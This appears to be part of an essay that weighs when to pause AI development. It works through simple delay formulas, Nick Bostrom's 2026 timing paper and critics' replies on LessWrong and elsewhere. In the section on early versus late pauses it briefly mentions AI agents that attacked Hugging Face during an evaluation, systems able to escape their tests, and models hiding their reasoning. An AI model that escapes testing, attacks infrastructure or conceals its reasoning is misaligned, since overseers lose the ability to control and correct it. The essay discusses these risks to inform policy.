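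It makes sense to keep waiting as long as the next bit of delay removes more risk than it costs. Waiting removes risk at the rate *kd* × e^(−*kt*), which falls as researchers solve the easier problems. Setting this equal to *c* gives the best delay:

*t* = (1/*k*) × ln(*kd*/*c*)

If *kd* is less than *c*, even a brief delay does more harm than good, so the best delay is zero. In the table, *d* is 0.18 and *a* is 0.02, so the risk without delay is 20%.

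| Speed of safety progress (*k*) | Yearly cost of waiting (*c*) | Best delay | Risk after that delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | About 6 years | 7% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | None | 20% |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | About 44 years | 4% |

So people who agree that the risk is 20% can disagree about whether to wait 44 years or not at all.

Someone who thinks a halt would deprive alignment research of the models it needs will set *k* low, as in the second row. But a higher *k* doesn't always make the best delay longer. If *k* were 1, the best delay would be only about three years, because researchers would finish most of the work by then. With *c* at 0.01 and *d* at 0.18, the best delay is never more than seven years, whatever the value of *k*.

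A delay of decades therefore needs a lower *c* or a higher *d*. Someone who counts future generations sets *c* low, because a few decades are a small part of humanity's possible future. MIRI's researchers can justify a long delay without setting *c* low, because they think the danger is great. If *d* is 0.9, *k* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.01, the best delay is 30 years.

The model assumes that research progresses fastest at the start. If alignment needs a theory that takes forty years to find, the first decades might remove almost no risk, and the formula would wrongly give an optimal delay of zero. With *c* at 0.01, a forty-year delay would lose 40 points, which would be worthwhile to remove a risk of 90 points but not one of 18.

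The model also leaves out the possibility that a halt fails. In the first row, waiting reduces the total loss from 20 points to about 13, including the remaining risk and the losses from delay. If a failed halt led to a loss of 30 points, attempting a halt would be worthwhile only if the chance of failure were below about 40%.

### Bostrom's calculation

The best-known attempt to work out the trade-off is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The paper mostly favors building superintelligence fairly soon, which surprised some of his readers because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* had introduced many people to the dangers of AI.

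Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* view. He leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it, since everyone now alive will otherwise die within a few decades.

He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence cured aging and kept everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Launching it now instead of never would then raise life expectancy as long as

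(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. The result depends heavily on the cure for aging. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

People can also wait and launch later, when the risk is lower. Bostrom's formula for the best delay looks much like the one above:

*t* = (1/*k*) × ln(*p*(*m*₀ + *k*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁))

Here *p* is the starting risk, and research can eventually remove all of it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ (1/40) before a successful launch and *m*₁ (1/1,400) after it. Waiting therefore keeps the yearly death rate higher by *m*₀ − *m*₁, or about 2.4 percentage points. The extra *m*₀ on top accounts for people losing less by waiting if the launch would have killed them anyway.

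| Risk removed per year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

(The figure of 31 years corrects a misprint in the paper, which a reader found by rerunning the formula.)

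Most of these delays are short, but the risk people would accept at launch is not always small. When research removes 10% of the risk each year, the model launches once the risk falls to about 19%, however high it started.

The formula's answer depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom's 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but his figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The rate is lower because many people are young, and it will rise as they age. If we use 0.9% to allow for a decade of aging, the formula's answer for a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress rises from eight months to almost ten years. So Bostrom's simple model probably overstates the loss from a short wait, even for someone who cares only about people now alive.

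Bostrom's further assumptions also change the best time to launch. With a 50% risk and 1% yearly progress, the best choice in his simple model is to launch immediately. If people care 3% less about each later year, it is best to wait 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, it is best to launch immediately again. If people also value the first extra decades of life more than the later centuries, the best wait is about four years. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

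He is more confident in the general pattern that long delays make sense only if the risk is very high and safety research moves at a middling speed. If research is very fast, it is soon finished, and if it is very slow, there is little point in waiting for it. The best date also varies between people. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the delay.

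### The replies to Bostrom

Most of Bostrom's critics object more to what he leaves out than to his mathematics. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, the researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that besides long and healthy lives, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for relatives gives reasons both for and against waiting, since people love their grandparents as well as their grandchildren. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end needed a separate analysis.

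Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Bostrom's choice of moral view had settled the answer in advance. If only people alive now matter, and only AI can save them from death, then humanity should obviously take enormous risks to build it. By the same reasoning, Habryka said, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that he didn't claim the view was correct, only that it might deserve some weight. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations, but said this was drastically different from not caring whether humanity goes extinct.

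Another commenter tested how much the results depend on this indifference to future generations. If people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations, and the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. They would still expect to live about 1,000 more years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. Wherever Bostrom's simple model had favored launching immediately, the best choice became a delay of at least four years. This is the most useful of the replies, because it keeps all of Bostrom's other assumptions and shows that a modest concern for future people is enough to change his conclusion.

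One reader objected that because Bostrom's simplest model uses average life expectancy, it counts a 97% chance that everyone dies as exactly as bad as the certain death of 97% of people. Almost nobody would agree to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, and a 97% chance of killing everyone seems even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when the gamble raises life expectancy, and that calling such a risk acceptable would be misleading.

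Other readers questioned whether superintelligence is the only way to avoid an early death. Ordinary medicine might slow aging within a few decades, perhaps with the help of existing AI systems. Bostrom's paper includes this possibility, and he agrees it would justify a longer wait, but his critics wanted him to estimate how likely it is. They also said that a few rich people might keep the treatments for themselves, or that whoever controlled a superintelligence might make everyone else's life worse than death. Either possibility would make an early launch less attractive.

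In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk, and he doubts they would. He expects that an ordinary person, asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a thousand years of life, would answer with an expletive, not 20% or even 1%. He may be right, but this is a guess, and a healthy 30-year-old and a dying patient might answer very differently.

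Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper loosely in support of going faster. That same month, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summarized its argument in *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". He added that pausing might make sense at the very end, though it would be risky.

### Future generations

Bostrom had helped to establish the opposite argument, known as the *longtermist* view. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, he argued that if everyone who might ever live counts, even a very long delay in developing technology can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. In 2013 he estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. On that estimate, the cut would outweigh all the deaths in a year of waiting.

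The argument also works with less extreme numbers. Suppose humanity could last another million years if it survives this century. A 30-year delay would use up 0.003% of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.003 percentage points. In the model at the start of this section, *c* would be about one in a million. With *k* at 0.05, the best delay would then be about 180 years. That is only about four times the best delay when *c* was a thousand times higher, because little removable risk is left after a century or so.

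People who would die during a halt can object that the harm falls almost entirely on them. At today's death rate, about 1.9 billion people would die during a 30-year halt. If superintelligence could have saved them all, someone who counts only people now alive should accept the halt only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 23 percentage points. One supporter of Bostrom's paper complained on LessWrong that the forum's users avoid giving these deaths serious weight, though their own parents may be among the dead.

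A longtermist can accept that these deaths are a terrible loss and still think extinction would be worse, since it would also prevent all future lives. But this answer is less convincing when a halt reduces the risk only slightly. Few people would let a billion others die to make extinction 0.003 percentage points less likely, even if that had the higher expected value. Many people care about both people alive now and future people, and their *c* would be somewhere between the longtermist's and Bostrom's.

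Waiting can also be dangerous for future generations. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) points out that a safe superintelligence could protect humanity from other threats, such as engineered diseases. Delay reduces the total risk of extinction if AI is the greater danger, but tends to increase it if the other dangers are greater. In *A simple model of AI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily accepting a few percent risk from AI could be rational for humanity as a whole. In that model, people should wait only as long as safety research reduces the risk from AI faster than other dangers add to the total risk.

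Scott Alexander, writing about the 2023 pause debate in Astral Codex Ten, gave AI about a 20% chance of destroying the world. But he thought that without AI there was at least a 50% chance that humanity would be dead or in severe decline within a century. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 0.7% a year. With *c* set to that rate, the model's best delay is five years when *k* is 0.05 and eight when it is 0.2. These delays are probably too short, because severe decline isn't as bad as extinction and Alexander expects the crisis to take a few generations to arrive. He concluded that short, carefully planned pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to the non-AI risks.

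### Now or at the last moment?

In the model so far, every year of waiting counts the same. But alignment researchers may learn more in a year with a nearly dangerous system than in several years with a weaker one, which is the reasoning behind the surgical pause.

Bostrom's more detailed model gives the same result. He assumes that once a system is ready to launch, researchers can examine it and use it to help with their work. In his main scenarios, they remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the next year, which cuts the risk almost in half within 16 months. At the 5% a year he assumes for some of the time before the system is ready, 16 months of work would remove only about 6%. Bostrom therefore recommends moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing briefly before using it widely, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".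 In many of his scenarios, speeding up the earlier stage is best.

The advantage of a late stop comes from those assumed rates, which nobody has measured. Bostrom also separates building a system from launching it, as if the system could do little harm while researchers study it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, before anyone had decided to release them. A pause comes too late if a system that can escape its tests already exists when it begins.

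The other argument for waiting is political. If a stop comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to support another when it matters more. Campaigners for an early stop reply that one pause doesn't use up public support, which may grow as the idea becomes familiar. They add that people are unlikely to agree to a stop at short notice if nobody has asked them before.

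A late stop also requires someone to recognize the right moment. Alexander calls this the obvious problem with a surgical pause, because developers may not know when they are about to build something dangerous or how far ahead of their rivals they are. Supporters answer that developers should leave a wide margin for error. But a wide enough margin could mean stopping now, especially if models are getting better at hiding their reasoning and AI is speeding up its own development.

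Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the world will accept only one two-year stop. If *k* is 0.05 now and 0.5 just before the dangerous systems arrive, an early stop removes 1.7 percentage points of risk and a late one removes 11.4. The late stop is better if governments have more than a 15% chance of recognizing the moment and managing to stop. But if today's models are so useful that *k* is 0.3 now, an early stop removes 8.1 points, and the late one is better only if that chance is above 71%.

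In 2023 Amodei saw little point in a pause, but he thinks extra time has since become valuable. He wants it partly for public debate about how society should use AI. That debate could start immediately, without a stronger model.

Even if governments stop AI development later, they need to prepare early, because the inspections and chip monitoring in MIRI's draft treaty would take years to set up. If dangerous systems are three years away, governments that want the option of stopping them have to start this work now, whether or not they also stop development now. MIRI's "off switch" would give them that option without committing them to a date. But AI would keep improving while they built it, and the dangerous systems might arrive first.
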